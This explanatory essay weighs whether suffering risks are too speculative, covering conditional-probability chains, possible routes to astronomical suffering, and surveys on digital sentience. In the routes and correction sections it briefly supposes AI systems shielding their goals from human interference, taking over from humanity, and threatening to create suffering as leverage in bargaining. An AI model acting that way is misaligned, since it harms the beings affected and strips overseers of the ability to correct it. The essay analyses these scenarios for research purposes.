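# Are Suffering Risks Too Speculative? The Argument from Long Chains of Assumptions

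## What is the conjunctive critique of suffering risks?

Suffering risks, or s-risks, are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, far exceeding all suffering on Earth so far. The idea developed among people who study how present choices affect the very long-term future, many of them in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. They had focused mostly on human extinction, but in the 2010s the essayist Brian Tomasik and a handful of others began to argue that survival could also turn out horribly, for instance if a civilisation spread through the galaxy and filled it with minds that suffer. Fewer than 50 people worldwide work explicitly on s-risks, according to *‘S-risks’*, an 80,000 Hours overview for people choosing careers.

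The conjunctive critique is the objection that suffering risks are too speculative because astronomical suffering would require several things all to be true. A civilisation would have to get into space, computers would have to be able to feel, something would have to go badly wrong with values or politics, and the problem would have to go uncorrected. If each of these is uncertain, all of them together look very unlikely. People who take suffering risks seriously reply that the risk is disjunctive, meaning that astronomical suffering could come about in many ways and only one of them needs to happen.

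### What counts as a suffering risk

Max Daniel (2017), in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *S-risks*, defined s-risks as risks of outcomes involving severe suffering across the cosmos, far exceeding all the suffering on Earth so far. Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, also sets a high bar, requiring an s-risk to exceed current suffering by several orders of magnitude. Baumann therefore excludes animal farming, even though the meat industry was killing about 70 billion land animals a year by 2020, many of them from factory farms, according to DiGiovanni in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*.

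David Althaus and Lukas Gloor had earlier set a different threshold in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016). They wrote of suffering in "cosmically significant amounts", meaning significant relative to the future suffering that one expects and could influence. Whether an outcome counts therefore depends partly on how much suffering one expects. An outcome a thousand times worse than all the suffering in Earth's history would be an s-risk under Daniel's definition, but someone who expects far more suffering elsewhere in the future might not count it under Althaus and Gloor's.

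Neither yardstick settles whether a future containing both happiness and suffering counts as an s-risk. On a broad definition, any future with astronomical suffering counts, even if it holds more happiness. Althaus and Gloor, for example, apply the term to an event that creates 10^25 unhappy beings in a future that already has 10^35 happy ones, which is one unhappy being for every ten billion happy ones. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, likewise reports that writers on the subject generally include mixed outcomes if they contain vast severe suffering. On a narrow definition, only futures worse than extinction count. Daniel's talk contains both ideas. He presents s-risks as outcomes worse than extinction, then allows that a universe one quarter full of suffering and three quarters full of happiness might be one too.

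The probability of an s-risk depends heavily on which definition is used. In a civilisation of 10^35 beings, even a tiny failure rate is enough for an s-risk in the broad sense, whereas the narrow sense requires suffering to dominate. 80,000 Hours accordingly treats vast future suffering as a real possibility but worse-than-extinction outcomes as very unlikely. A critic who calls s-risks improbable therefore needs to specify which sense they mean.

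Baumann sorts s-risks by how they would come about:

- Incidental s-risks are side effects of some other goal. An advanced AI system might run huge numbers of simulations containing sentient minds in order to predict what other agents will do.
- Agential s-risks involve someone who wants to cause harm, such as a sadistic ruler with advanced technology.
- Natural s-risks involve no powerful agent at all. Wild animals might suffer on many planets as they do on this one.

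If humans carried wildlife to other planets, Baumann would class the resulting suffering as incidental. He worries least about the natural type, since nobody has seen any sign of life elsewhere. The conjunctive critique likewise applies mainly to the other two types, because they depend on a long series of future developments.

### The probability of chains and of alternatives

The critique rests on a rule about conditional probability, the probability of one thing given that another is true. P(B|A) stands for the probability of B given A. For three conditions the rule is:

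P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B)

The probability that A, B and C all hold is the probability of A, times the probability of B if A holds, times the probability of C if both A and B hold. The same rule extends to any number of conditions. The result can never exceed the probability of the least likely condition on its own, and adding a condition can never raise it.

A and B are independent if learning that A is true leaves the probability of B unchanged, so that P(B|A) = P(B). Multiplying their unconditional probabilities gives the probability of both only if they are independent. Suppose that space settlement and the creation of digital minds each have a probability of 0.5. If they are independent, the chance of both is 0.25. But a civilisation able to settle space would probably also have very advanced computers. If settlement raises the probability of digital minds to 0.9,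 the chance of both is 0.45. The critic therefore has to estimate how likely each step is once the earlier ones have happened, which is harder than estimating its unconditional probability.

For alternatives the calculation runs through the chance that none of them happens. If there are n independent routes with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

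If three independent routes each have a 10% probability, the probability that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%. If the routes are not independent, that probability still lies between the probability of the most likely route and the sum of all the routes' probabilities. If every route requires a shared step S, then P(at least one) = P(S) × P(at least one|S), so adding more routes that require S cannot raise the probability above P(S).

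### The critique, premise by premise

The complaint turns up mostly in the writings of people who reject it. Althaus and Gloor imagine a reader who finds the scenarios "extremely speculative" and discounts them, and Baumann (2017), in *S-risk FAQ*, answers the question whether it isn't all "rather far-fetched". Put together from these remarks and from broader criticism of long-range forecasting, the argument in its strongest form goes like this:

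1. Astronomical suffering requires a civilisation that settles space.
2. It requires digital sentience, the capacity of a computer-based mind to have experiences, including suffering.
3. It requires harmful values or conflict that lead to such minds suffering.
4. It requires that nobody corrects the situation later.
5. Each of these steps is uncertain, even given the ones before it.
6. The probability of the whole scenario is the product of the steps, and so is small.
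7. Vivid detail makes the scenario seem likelier than this.

Space settlement is one of the assumptions because of the scale s-risks require. Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018), in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, argue that nearly all the expected value or disvalue of a future with humanity lies in scenarios where people or their descendants colonise space, because those scenarios contain far more beings. If farming tens of billions of animals a year is too small to count as an s-risk, a catastrophe on a single planet probably is too. Settlement may not happen, however. Baumann (2017), in an introduction to s-risks, expects it to become feasible eventually but leaves open whether there will be much interest in it.

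The potential scale of the suffering depends on digital sentience, because programs are easy to copy and a civilisation could run far more digital minds than it could feed animals or people. DiGiovanni describes the claim that computers can be sentient as philosophically controversial. Baumann thinks most experts accept it in theory, but adds that it is by no means a certainty.

Even a civilisation with the room and the minds needs some reason to make those minds suffer. Baumann admits that advanced technology makes everything easier, so it is no argument for s-risks without a motive. Among the general reasons to expect s-risks to be very improbable, DiGiovanni lists the incentive that most intelligent agents have to shape the future around goals other than suffering. Daniel discusses a sharper version, on which a universe filled with suffering is so specific an outcome that someone would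 have to aim at it. He agrees that such evil intent is very unlikely but denies that it is necessary, because indifference or a conflict that neither side wanted could have the same result. The critique is therefore stronger if it claims only that s-risks require harmful values (including indifference) or conflict, and not that they require malice.

Later generations might also be able to stop the suffering. Baumann grants that they will probably know more about which s-risks are serious, which gives them an advantage in finding remedies. For the suffering to continue regardless, the world would have to enter what DiGiovanni calls a persistent state, one that it does not leave for a very long time, if ever. An AI system that protected its own goals from human interference might bring one about, but that is another event the risk depends on.

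In *Epistemics (Part 10)*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2025) gives a general reason to think that the steps are uncertain enough for their product to be small, though he is criticizing longtermism, the view that influencing the long-term future should be a priority, and not s-risks by name. His main example is the "time of perils" hypothesis that humanity faces a high risk of catastrophe now but will soon be much safer. To support the largest estimates of the future's value, Thorstad says, the risk must be startlingly high this century, fall by perhaps four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries, and then stay low for a million years or more. He sees no obvious reason to give that conjunction a probability near 1%, or even near 10^-15. There are countless strong claims about the far future, and since many of them exclude one another, most must have very low probabilities.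 Anyone who assigns more than a trivial probability to several such claims together needs to argue for it.

This applies only partly to s-risks. It applies strongly to a story with many particulars, because such a story has countless alternatives. The claim that a civilisation from Earth settles space has only one alternative, that none does, and the arithmetic does not force its probability down. Richard Yetter Chappell, another philosopher, made a related complaint in reply to Thorstad. He argued that people reasonably disagree about which claims are implausible to begin with, so a critic cannot treat one set of starting assumptions as the default. Still, the demand for evidence is fair, and DiGiovanni concedes that direct empirical evidence for s-risks is lacking.

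Daniel's talk is a good example of vivid detail. It opens with a plot from the television series *Black Mirror*, in which a digital copy of a woman refuses to run her owner's smart home. To break her will, an operator speeds up time for her, so that she spends months in solitary confinement while only a few seconds pass for him. The story makes s-risks much easier to imagine, but the copied mind, the household job and the sped-up time are all extra conditions, and each can only lower the probability of the story as told. Daniel himself says the story is virtually certain not to happen, and he uses it to represent a wider class of scenarios. Baumann worries that a detailed example will seem more representative than it is, so he sketches many scenarios briefly.

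### One chain, worked through

The following numbers are illustrative, not estimates. The chain splits the premise about digital minds in two because such minds might be possible but never exist in large numbers.

| Step | Probability, given the steps above it | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| A civilisation from Earth settles space | 0.5 | 50% |
| Digital sentience is possible | 0.5 | 25% |
| The civilisation creates digital minds in vast numbers | 0.5 | 12.5% |
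| Harmful values or conflict make those minds suffer severely | 0.2 | 2.5% |
| Nobody corrects this later | 0.5 | 1.25% |

Multiplying the five probabilities gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.0125, or 1 in 80. No step is far-fetched, and four of the five have a probability of 0.5, yet most people who accepted each step separately would probably be surprised by the result. A sixth step at 0.5, such as the narrow definition's requirement that the suffering outweigh everything good in that future, would halve the probability to 0.625%.

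### Three conclusions a critic may draw

The worked chain does not support the conclusion that the probability is negligible, since few people would ignore a 1 in 80 chance of a serious disaster. Thorstad mentions the mathematician Émile Borel, who proposed disregarding probabilities of around one in a million. Getting from 1.25% to below that figure would take fourteen more steps at 0.5, or much lower values for some of the existing five steps. Whether a tiny probability of vast harm should guide action is a different question.

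A more modest critic may conclude only that the probability is lower than advocates say. That requires an estimate to compare against, but advocates seldom give a number. Baumann argues that the probability is "not negligible", and 1.25% easily meets that standard. Daniel makes the stronger claim that s-risks are not much less likely than human extinction caused by AI. The chain of assumptions could seriously weaken that claim, provided that the critic also breaks extinction into steps.

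One could also conclude that nobody can estimate the probability, and the example lends this some support. If each 0.5 becomes 0.7 and the 0.2 becomes 0.4, the product is 9.6%; if they become 0.3 and 0.1, it is about 0.08%. Modest differences of opinion about each step therefore change the answer by a factor of more than a hundred. Baumann acknowledges that s-risks offer no clear feedback for correcting such judgements. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible* agrees that a precise figure is out of reach, but maintains that it would be unreasonable to treat the probability as low enough to neglect, which requires at least a rough lower bound. The sceptic has a similar problem, because if the steps have no defensible probabilities, the sceptic cannot claim to know that their product is small.

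## Which steps does astronomical suffering require?

The worked chain treats all five of its steps as necessary, but some are needed only in particular scenarios. For example, if computers will never feel anything, enslaved software could not suffer, but animals on other planets still could. An improbable step makes every suffering risk improbable only if every risk depends on it. So it matters how many scenarios depend on a step, as well as how likely the step is.

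### Six routes

Most of the routes that people working on s-risks discuss appear in the guide by DiGiovanni. Six of them cover the ground fairly well:

- Exploited digital workers. A civilisation runs vast numbers of minds to do its computational work, and they suffer because nobody took the trouble to design them differently.
- Sentient simulations. Someone simulates a world in such detail that the creatures in it have experiences. A civilisation worried about meeting aliens might simulate the evolution of many kinds of intelligent life to predict how they would behave, with countless generations of suffering animals along the way.
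- Spread of wildlife. People seed other planets with life, and predation, hunger and disease do there what they have always done on Earth.
- Conflict between powerful agents. AI systems with different goals fail to reach a compromise, and one of them creates suffering to put pressure on another.
- Cruel rulers. A sadistic or vengeful person gains lasting control of very advanced technology.
- A flawed attempt at instilling good values. Developers try to give a powerful AI system humane goals and almost succeed, so that it cares a great deal about minds but has a badly wrong idea of what is good for them.

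### Survival and continued technological progress

All six routes need a technological civilisation that lasts long enough to become far more powerful than today's, and ours might not. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 experts when computers capable of subjective experience might exist. The obstacle participants mentioned most often by far was a catastrophe happening first. Baumann cites a 19% chance of extinction or collapse, from a Global Priorities Project report, but thinks it is too high. Even if the figure is right, it would lower the probability of an s-risk by only about a fifth.

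Many disasters would not rule out astronomical suffering. Lukas Gloor has estimated a roughly 80 to 90% chance that a catastrophe from engineered disease or nuclear war would only delay space settlement, because some people would probably survive and rebuild, though he admits that he is mostly deferring to others who have studied the question. He distinguishes these disasters from a takeover by superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human. A nuclear war sets technology back, whereas an AI system that killed or sidelined humanity would continue developing it. Exploited workers and sentient simulations could exist without any living humans, but they would require something from Earth to keep its technology.

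It must also keep improving that technology. Baumann sees no reason to expect progress to halt soon, barring some globally destabilising event. That seems right, but it supports this step less than it appears to, because the larger s-risks assume a civilisation that can use the energy of whole stars, and progress that doesn't halt soon could still halt long before that point. Still, this is probably the easiest step for advocates to defend.

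### Space settlement

The astronomical scale of s-risks depends mostly on space colonization. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) cites published estimates that a single star could support 10^25 minds and that humanity could eventually reach tens of millions of galaxies.

Nobody has been to Mars. Voyager 1, leaving the solar system at about 17 kilometres per second, would take about 75,000 years to cover the distance to the nearest star. A ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would need a little over 40 years, but every kilogram of it would carry as much energy as roughly 100 kilotons of TNT, several times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, and the ship would have to shed that energy to stop. People or machines would then have to build an industry out of raw rock, which nobody has done even on the Moon. None of this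 violates the laws of physics, but nobody has shown that it can work as a whole, and perhaps few people will want to go.

On the other hand, settlers would have an extremely long time to succeed, and a few determined groups would be enough. Machines could go instead of people, which removes the need for air and food and makes long journeys less of an obstacle. Gloor adds that more matter and energy would help with almost any large goal, so an AI system might expand into space even if none of its goals concerned space itself. These are decent reasons to think that settlement is more likely than it feels, but they fall well short of showing that it is likely. The probability of 0.5 used in the worked chain is hard to fault as either too high or too low.

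Interstellar travel may not be necessary. If one star can support 10^25 minds, a civilisation that never left the solar system could still produce suffering far beyond anything in Earth's history. Gloor notes that a civilisation might even stay on Earth and devote all the energy it could physically get to running digital minds. Earth intercepts about one part in two billion of the Sun's output. If the number of minds is proportional to the energy available, computers using all that sunlight could support roughly 5 × 10^15 minds, or more than 500,000 per living person. This is an upper limit, since it leaves no sunlight for anything else and assumes the 10^25 figure is correct. If one mind in a hundred suffered severely, the victims would outnumber the land animals killed for meat each year by several hundred to one.

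Large-scale suffering confined to the solar system could be an s-risk by a standard that compares it with Earth's past, especially if it went on for a long time. It might not be one by the standard Althaus and Gloor use, which compares it with the future suffering one expects, because the same thing around every reachable star would be so much worse. A critic who relies on the difficulty of interstellar travel is therefore also relying on a definition. The spread of wildlife, however, does require reaching other stars, because the solar system has few places where animals could live.

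### Digital sentience

Of these steps, the creation of digital minds has had the most attention lately. In February and March 2025, Caviola and Saad surveyed a group that included digital minds researchers, AI researchers, philosophers, cognitive scientists and seven professional forecasters. The median answer was a 90% probability that digital minds are possible in principle and a 73% probability that someone will eventually create one. The median probability that this would happen was 20% by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. Only eight of the 66 people who answered thought it less than 50% likely that digital minds would ever exist. The question covered only minds with a capacity for welfare at least roughly as large as a human's, which should have pushed the estimates down.

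Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who already found digital minds plausible or important. There is a hint of this in their data, where the median probability for 2040 was about 50% among the digital minds researchers and 15% among the forecasters. However, seven people are too few to put much weight on.

A larger survey with a less specialised sample found similar results. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 582 researchers who had published at major AI conferences, and reported the results in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025). The median probabilities for AI with subjective experience were 25% by 2034 and 70% by 2100. The median probability that it will never exist was 10%, but the mean was about 29% because a minority thought this quite likely. AI researchers have no special training in consciousness, and both surveys measure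 opinion.

Replacing the worked chain's two digital steps, which together come to 25%, with the survey's 73% would raise the final result from 1.25% to about 3.7%. This substitution favors advocates because the 73% is for one digital mind, while astronomical suffering would require vast numbers of them. But it also slightly understates the result, because many participants had already allowed for the risk of an earlier catastrophe, and a chain with its own survival step would count that risk twice.

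Much of the support for digital minds rests on computational functionalism, the view that performing the right computations is enough for consciousness. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that this view is probably mistaken. A program is separate from the machine that runs it, so it can run on any suitable computer. Seth thinks that what a brain does can't be separated so cleanly from what it is made of. A neuron has to keep itself alive, and some of its firing may serve to stop harmful chemicals from building up. Living cells also continually rebuild their own material and boundaries, a property that biologists call autopoiesis and that computers lack. Seth suspects that experience arises from the processes that keep an organism alive, and he concludes that conscious AI is unlikely on current trajectories.

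The case for s-risks would be weakened even if Seth were only partly right. As *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) points out, he distinguishes the claim that life is necessary for consciousness from the claim that computation is insufficient for it. The second claim alone is very likely enough to rule out consciousness in ordinary digital computers. The philosopher Ned Block's "meat hypothesis" would also rule it out, because it holds that consciousness may depend on the particular biological mechanisms that carry out the brain's computations, as well as on the computations.

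Klatzmann and Doerig (2026), in *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI*, reply that it matters why biology is supposed to be special. On one version of the view, biology is special in itself, so experience would vanish even if a chip did everything that the piece of brain it replaced had done. A patient with such a chip would behave exactly as before and insist on being conscious. No experiment could show that the patient was not conscious, because experiments on consciousness depend on what people report or do. Klatzmann and Doerig conclude that nobody could gather evidence for this version of the view.

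Alternatively, living tissue might be special because it can process information in ways that computers cannot. This claim is testable, but its supporters have to find a feature that is both unique to biology and important for consciousness. Klatzmann and Doerig think there is little evidence of one so far. Pointing out a difference between biology and computers isn't enough. For example, the atmosphere varies continuously and computers work in discrete steps, yet computer models capture a good deal about how hurricanes form and move.

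This weakens the biological case without removing it. Klatzmann and Doerig accept that the untestable version could be true, and nobody can refute it. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) concludes that high confidence either way is difficult to justify, which seems sensible. Gloor thinks that a credence of 5% or less is unlikely to be warranted, since most philosophers of mind believe that digital sentience is possible. The surveys support this claim, but they do not settle the step, and someone impressed by Seth's arguments could reasonably stay well below the survey medians.

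Even a program that has experiences might be unable to suffer. Sotala and Gloor note that suffering might require something quite specific, such as a particular kind of self-model, in which case fewer programs would suffer by accident. But if very simple algorithms can suffer, a civilisation that isn't paying attention could create them in enormous numbers.

Gloor answers that even if digital sentience is impossible, a civilisation could use whatever materials do support consciousness. Seth leaves room for this, since he accepts that living systems might not have to be made of carbon. But a civilisation would have a practical reason to build with living tissue only if tissue could process information in ways that chips cannot. Some of what it built might then suffer. If chips did everything just as well, they would do the work without anyone feeling anything. Dreksler and colleagues found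 that most AI researchers did not think subjective experience necessary for any of the jobs on their list, which included therapist and judge. So of the biological views, the one on which tissue is special in itself, and not for how it processes information, most reduces the risk of exploited workers suffering, though it does not reduce the risk to animals on seeded planets.

### Cruelty, indifference or conflict

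For astronomical suffering to occur, a civilisation with enough room and enough minds must also make those minds suffer. Sotala and Gloor report an early argument by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that this probably would not happen. He argued that a civilisation able to settle space on a massive scale would probably also be able to give everyone at least a minimally decent life, and that while many people want the future to go well, hardly anyone wants it to go badly for its own sake.

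Suffering that nobody wants can still happen, partly because preventing it takes resources. Suppose that preventing some suffering takes an amount c, and that whoever is in charge would give up at most w to prevent it. The suffering happens if c is greater than w. For a sadist, who would give up resources to cause suffering, w is negative. For someone who doesn't care, w is zero, so the suffering happens if preventing it takes any resources at all. Malice is needed only when the painless option takes no more resources than the painful one.

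Factory farming causes suffering as a by-product. Baumann observes that most people don't approve of animal suffering, which happens because it accompanies cheap food. Sotala and Gloor describe how an AI system might also cause suffering as a by-product. Pain evolved because it helps steer behaviour, perhaps as the simplest way to do so. A superintelligent system that built worker robots or software agents might build pain into them for the same reason. Humans also evolved empathy, but they did so while living among others whose cooperation they needed, and a system that answered to nobody would not need cooperation.

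Wealth and cheap alternatives act on different sides of the inequality. Wealth raises w for anyone who cares even slightly, because a rich civilisation can spend more to avoid suffering, but it has no effect on an agent that doesn't care at all. Cheap alternatives lower c, and once the painless method is also the cheapest, even an indifferent agent will choose it. Sotala and Gloor cite West, who describes people as generally "not evil, just lazy". Machines reduced the demand for forced labour by working better than slaves, and meat grown from cells could do the same for factory farming if it became more efficient to produce.

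This is the best reason for optimism about digital workers. DiGiovanni agrees that if designing minds to work without suffering is very easy, an s-risk from this source is unlikely by default, but nobody knows how easy it is. In later work that Sotala and Gloor discuss, Bostrom notes that anxious or unhappy minds might be more productive. Abundance has not always prevented suffering, either. Sotala and Gloor mention that some 795 million people were going hungry while a third of all food produced was wasted.

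On some of the other routes, suffering is harder to replace. An accurate simulation of evolution has to include predators, though a coarser simulation might do for some purposes. West grants that the desire for efficiency could still produce game worlds full of sentient characters who exist to be hurt. Concern about suffering isn't always enough to prevent it, either. Sotala and Gloor imagine an AI system that follows classical utilitarianism, the view that one should maximise total happiness minus suffering, and that uses Bostrom's estimate that each second of delay in settling space loses 10^14 potential lives. The system would count the suffering of robots against creating them, but it might build them anyway because designing better ones would take too long.

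Conflict could also lead to astronomical suffering without indifference. An AI system might threaten to create suffering because its opponent cares about suffering, then carry out the threat when bargaining fails, even though both sides would have preferred a deal. DiGiovanni expects the well-studied reasons why rational people go to war to apply even to very intelligent agents.

An attempt to give an AI system good values could go wrong even if the developers had excellent intentions. Most possible goals have nothing to do with suffering, so a system that ends up with a random goal is unlikely to seek it. But if the developers almost succeed, the system's goals do refer to suffering, and a small error could make it seek suffering instead of preventing it. DiGiovanni recounts a harmless case at the AI company OpenAI, where researchers meant to train a language model to avoid outputs that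 people rated poorly, but a bug made it produce as many of them as possible. Such a reversal can therefore happen in training, though it is much less clear whether one could get past the checks on a system powerful enough to cause astronomical suffering.

Only the route through cruel rulers depends on malice. Malice on that scale is rare, but sadism, psychopathy, narcissism and manipulativeness tend to occur together, and DiGiovanni suggests people with these traits may be unusually good at gaining power. Vengeance is much more common than sadism, and many ordinary people think serious wrongdoers deserve to suffer more than deterrence requires.

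Most experts in Caviola and Saad's survey expected the overall welfare of digital minds to be neutral or positive ten years after the first one is created, while 20% expected it to be negative. The question assumed that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. These answers offer some reassurance about futures worse than extinction, but much less about s-risks under the broad definition.

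### Failure of later correction

Astronomical suffering can occur without the final step, permanent failure. Sotala and Gloor count an outcome as astronomical suffering if enough beings suffer at some point in time. With 10^25 minds around a star, a problem that affected one in a thousand would have more than a trillion victims for every human now alive, so a remedy might come too late even if it arrived within a few years. Every route does require that nobody prevents or stops the suffering in time, but this is a weaker condition than permanent failure when so many beings could suffer so quickly.

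People have to notice suffering before they can correct it. Max Daniel's talk for the Center on Long-Term Risk raises the possibility that the first sentient AI systems will be "voiceless", unable to communicate in language, so that people hurt them without realising it. Caviola and Saad's participants mostly expected a sizeable number of digital minds to claim that they have experiences or deserve legal protection. But their median estimate was that only 10% of digital minds would be built for human-like conversation, so a great many might never be able to say anything. They also expected the public to underestimate how much welfare these minds are capable of. The AI researchers whom Dreksler and colleagues surveyed gave a median estimate of 60% for the chance that people could tell whether an AI system had subjective experience.

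Once people notice the suffering, there is reason to hope they will act to stop it. DiGiovanni points to the long-run tendency for people to extend moral concern to more kinds of beings. Most countries eventually outlawed slavery, even though it was enormously profitable. But such changes can take a long time. The number of land animals killed for meat each year grew roughly sevenfold between 1970 and 2020, although arguments against factory farming were widely available throughout that period.

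Space settlement and AI could both make correction harder. DiGiovanni argues that settlers spread over astronomical distances may be unable to coordinate on any moral priority, and news of a change of heart on Earth would take years to reach even the nearest star. An AI system that protected its own goals could ignore moral arguments altogether. Gloor thinks that those who trust future generations to sort things out are picturing thoughtful, compassionate people who are still in charge, and that most of the danger lies in futures where such people have lost control. That reply is fair, but it also makes this step partly a consequence of the earlier ones, which affects how their probabilities should be multiplied.

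### How the routes share the steps

The table shows which steps each of the six routes requires. "For scale" means that a route could begin without the step but would probably need it to produce astronomical suffering.

| Route | Technology survives | Settlement beyond Earth | Digital sentience | Source of the harm | Nobody stops it in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploited digital workers | Yes | For scale | Yes, unless other artificial minds can do the work | Indifference | Yes |
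| Sentient simulations | Yes | For scale | Yes | Indifference | Yes, though a short run might be enough |
| Spread of wildlife | Yes | Yes, to other stars | No | Indifference, or a wish to leave nature alone | Yes |
| Conflict between powerful agents | Yes | For scale | For scale | Failed bargaining | Yes, though the harm could be quick |
| Cruel rulers | Yes | For scale | For scale | Sadism or vengeance | Yes |
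| Flawed attempt at good values | Yes | For scale | For scale | A mistake about what is good | Yes |

Survival is the clearest shared step, because all six routes close if technological civilisation ends for good. Space settlement comes next, although the Sun's energy, or even Earth's share of it, may be enough to meet some definitions of astronomical suffering. Doubts about digital sentience weaken the case considerably, because five routes would close or shrink without it, but they don't affect the spread of wildlife. Every route also needs a source of harm, and these sources differ between routes much more than the other steps do. Better bargaining between AI systems would not help animals on seeded planets, and a cure for sadism would not help digital workers. The worked chain combines all these sources into a single step at 0.2, which may be reasonable as a total but obscures that several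 different things would have to go right to prevent the harm. Combining the separate routes into one probability is a further problem.

Two of the routes, conflict and flawed values, also require AI systems powerful enough to shape the future, an assumption that has no separate column in the table. The other routes could in principle happen without such systems, but AI would make most of them easier.

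Natural suffering on other planets would not require the first four steps of the usual chain. If animals already live and suffer on some of the potentially billions of habitable planets in the Milky Way, their suffering requires no technology, settlers or computers. Human extinction would only remove one of the few things that might ever relieve it. The only remaining step is that nobody comes to help.

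## Are suffering risks much less likely than human extinction?

Nobody can observe how often civilisations end in astronomical suffering, so people tend to compare the likelihood of s-risks with that of human extinction, which they have thought about for longer. In published comparisons, s-risks range from roughly as likely as extinction to a hundred times less likely, but the people making these comparisons often had different outcomes in mind.

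### The published comparisons

The only overall figure comes from Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. The other comparisons don't use numbers. In 2017 Christiano guessed that s-risks were about 100 times less likely than human extinction. He seems to have been thinking mainly of "optimized suffering", in which an agent uses its resources to produce as much suffering as it can. Of the causes then under discussion, only conflict made much sense to him.

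| Who | Year | Outcomes considered | Likelihood compared with extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sotala and Gloor | 2017 | Severe suffering far beyond all suffering on Earth so far | Comparable |
| Daniel | 2017 | The same | Not much lower than for extinction caused by AI |
| Christiano | 2017 | Mainly optimised suffering | About 100 times lower |
| 80,000 Hours | 2022 | Outcomes worse than extinction | "Much lower" |
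| DiGiovanni | 2023 | The worst s-risks | Much lower |

DiGiovanni's judgement is somewhat more credible because it is a concession in a guide to reducing s-risks. 80,000 Hours adds that there has been too little research for anyone to know. It listed s-risks among its "emerging priorities" in 2026, but its only published profile on them was still the one from 2022.

Other guesses cover only one route to an s-risk. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, informally put the chance of a reversed goal, in which an error makes an AI system pursue the opposite of human values, at 1 in 30,000, give or take a factor of ten. A sceptic who had often made this kind of mistake in training thought that a system trained from scratch would most likely just fail to learn, and put the chance that it would kill everyone before anyone noticed at under one in a million. The sceptic did allow that the bug could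 be dangerous if developers inserted a goal into a system that already understood the world and took the goal literally. Another guess, which its author called wild, was that an s-risk is a tenth as likely as several AI systems becoming very powerful at around the same time.

There are far more estimates for extinction than for suffering risks. Aird (2020) compiled a database of estimates for existential risk, which covers extinction and anything else that would permanently and drastically curtail humanity's potential. The database has no entry for astronomical suffering. The philosopher Toby Ord put total existential risk at about 1 in 6 over the next century. Participants at a 2008 conference gave a median of 19% for extinction by 2100, while users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a median of 1%.

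Even a precise ratio would therefore leave the probability of s-risks very uncertain, because the database's estimates of existential catastrophe from AI run from 0.05% to 50%. If s-risks are 100 times less likely than that, their probability is between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 200. Aird also warns that the estimates are not very independent, since many of the people making them had seen one another's numbers. Christiano called his own 10% figure for the damage from failed alignment "kind of a random number", and there is no reason to think his guess about s-risks was any firmer.

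Estimates of existential risk already partly include s-risks. A future worse than extinction would curtail humanity's potential, so Ord's 1 in 6 should cover any such future that becomes unavoidable within the century. In February 2026, 59 people prominent in work on existential risk gave a median estimate of 25% for extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. People who lose control to an AI system might die, live comfortably without power, or suffer terribly, and the 25% covers all three outcomes.

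Attention has shifted since most of these comparisons appeared. Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, reports that people concerned with the long-term future now focus more on AI risks other than extinction. She suggests this is because alignment looks more promising than it did and people worry more about American governance, but she also finds sociological reasons plausible and is unsure how much to read into the change. The shift is weak evidence about s-risks, because risks other than extinction also include a lasting dictatorship on Earth, which could involve far less than astronomical suffering.

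### How the definition changes the comparison

The low judgements in the table mostly concern extreme outcomes. One online exchange shows how much this matters. A sceptic argued that s-risks had few plausible causes, because an AI system with no moral concerns would have little reason to make humans suffer when it could do without them. Someone replied that this was probably false under the usual definition of an s-risk. If an intergalactic civilisation used 0.01% of its resources to run programs that suffer, such as simulations of nature or extremely realistic video games, that would be an s-risk. The sceptic then explained that they had meant the biggest s-risks, those with widespread optimisation for suffering.

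Both of them could be right. If a civilisation controlled ten million galaxies and used 0.01% of its resources in ways that caused suffering, that would be a thousand galaxies' worth. The suffering would be enormous, but it could still be a minor feature of that civilisation, as illegal dogfighting is of ours. This outcome needs only some carelessness or a few people who cause suffering for entertainment. Optimised suffering on the same scale needs a powerful agent that wants suffering or wants to use it against somebody.

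Sotala and Gloor separate three kinds of outcome. In an astronomical suffering outcome, some fraction of a huge population, possibly a tiny one, suffers terribly. In a net suffering outcome, miserable lives outnumber happy ones at some point in time. In a pan-generational net suffering outcome, they do so across all the lives that will ever exist. If every life is mainly happy or mainly miserable, a net suffering outcome requires more than half of lives to be miserable, about 5,000 times the share in the 0.01% case. It must therefore be less likely than that case, though not necessarily by anything like the same factor.

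The same piece of evidence can even raise one probability and lower another. Sotala and Gloor discuss an argument by the researcher Carl Shulman about civilisations that devote some of their resources to producing as much pleasure or suffering as possible per unit of energy. If both take the same amount of energy to produce, a slight general preference for pleasure could make the total positive, making a net suffering outcome unlikely. But a civilisation that can produce optimised suffering might do so to extort others who care about suffering, which makes an astronomical suffering outcome more likely.

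An advocate and a critic could agree on the probability of every outcome and still disagree widely about how likely s-risks are, because they define them differently. Suppose, using invented numbers, that extinction has a probability of 10%, that astronomical suffering in the broad sense has a probability of 5%, and that one in twenty of the futures with astronomical suffering is worse than extinction. An advocate using the broad definition would say that s-risks are half as likely as extinction, while a critic using the narrow one would put them at 0.25%, or 40 times less likely than extinction.

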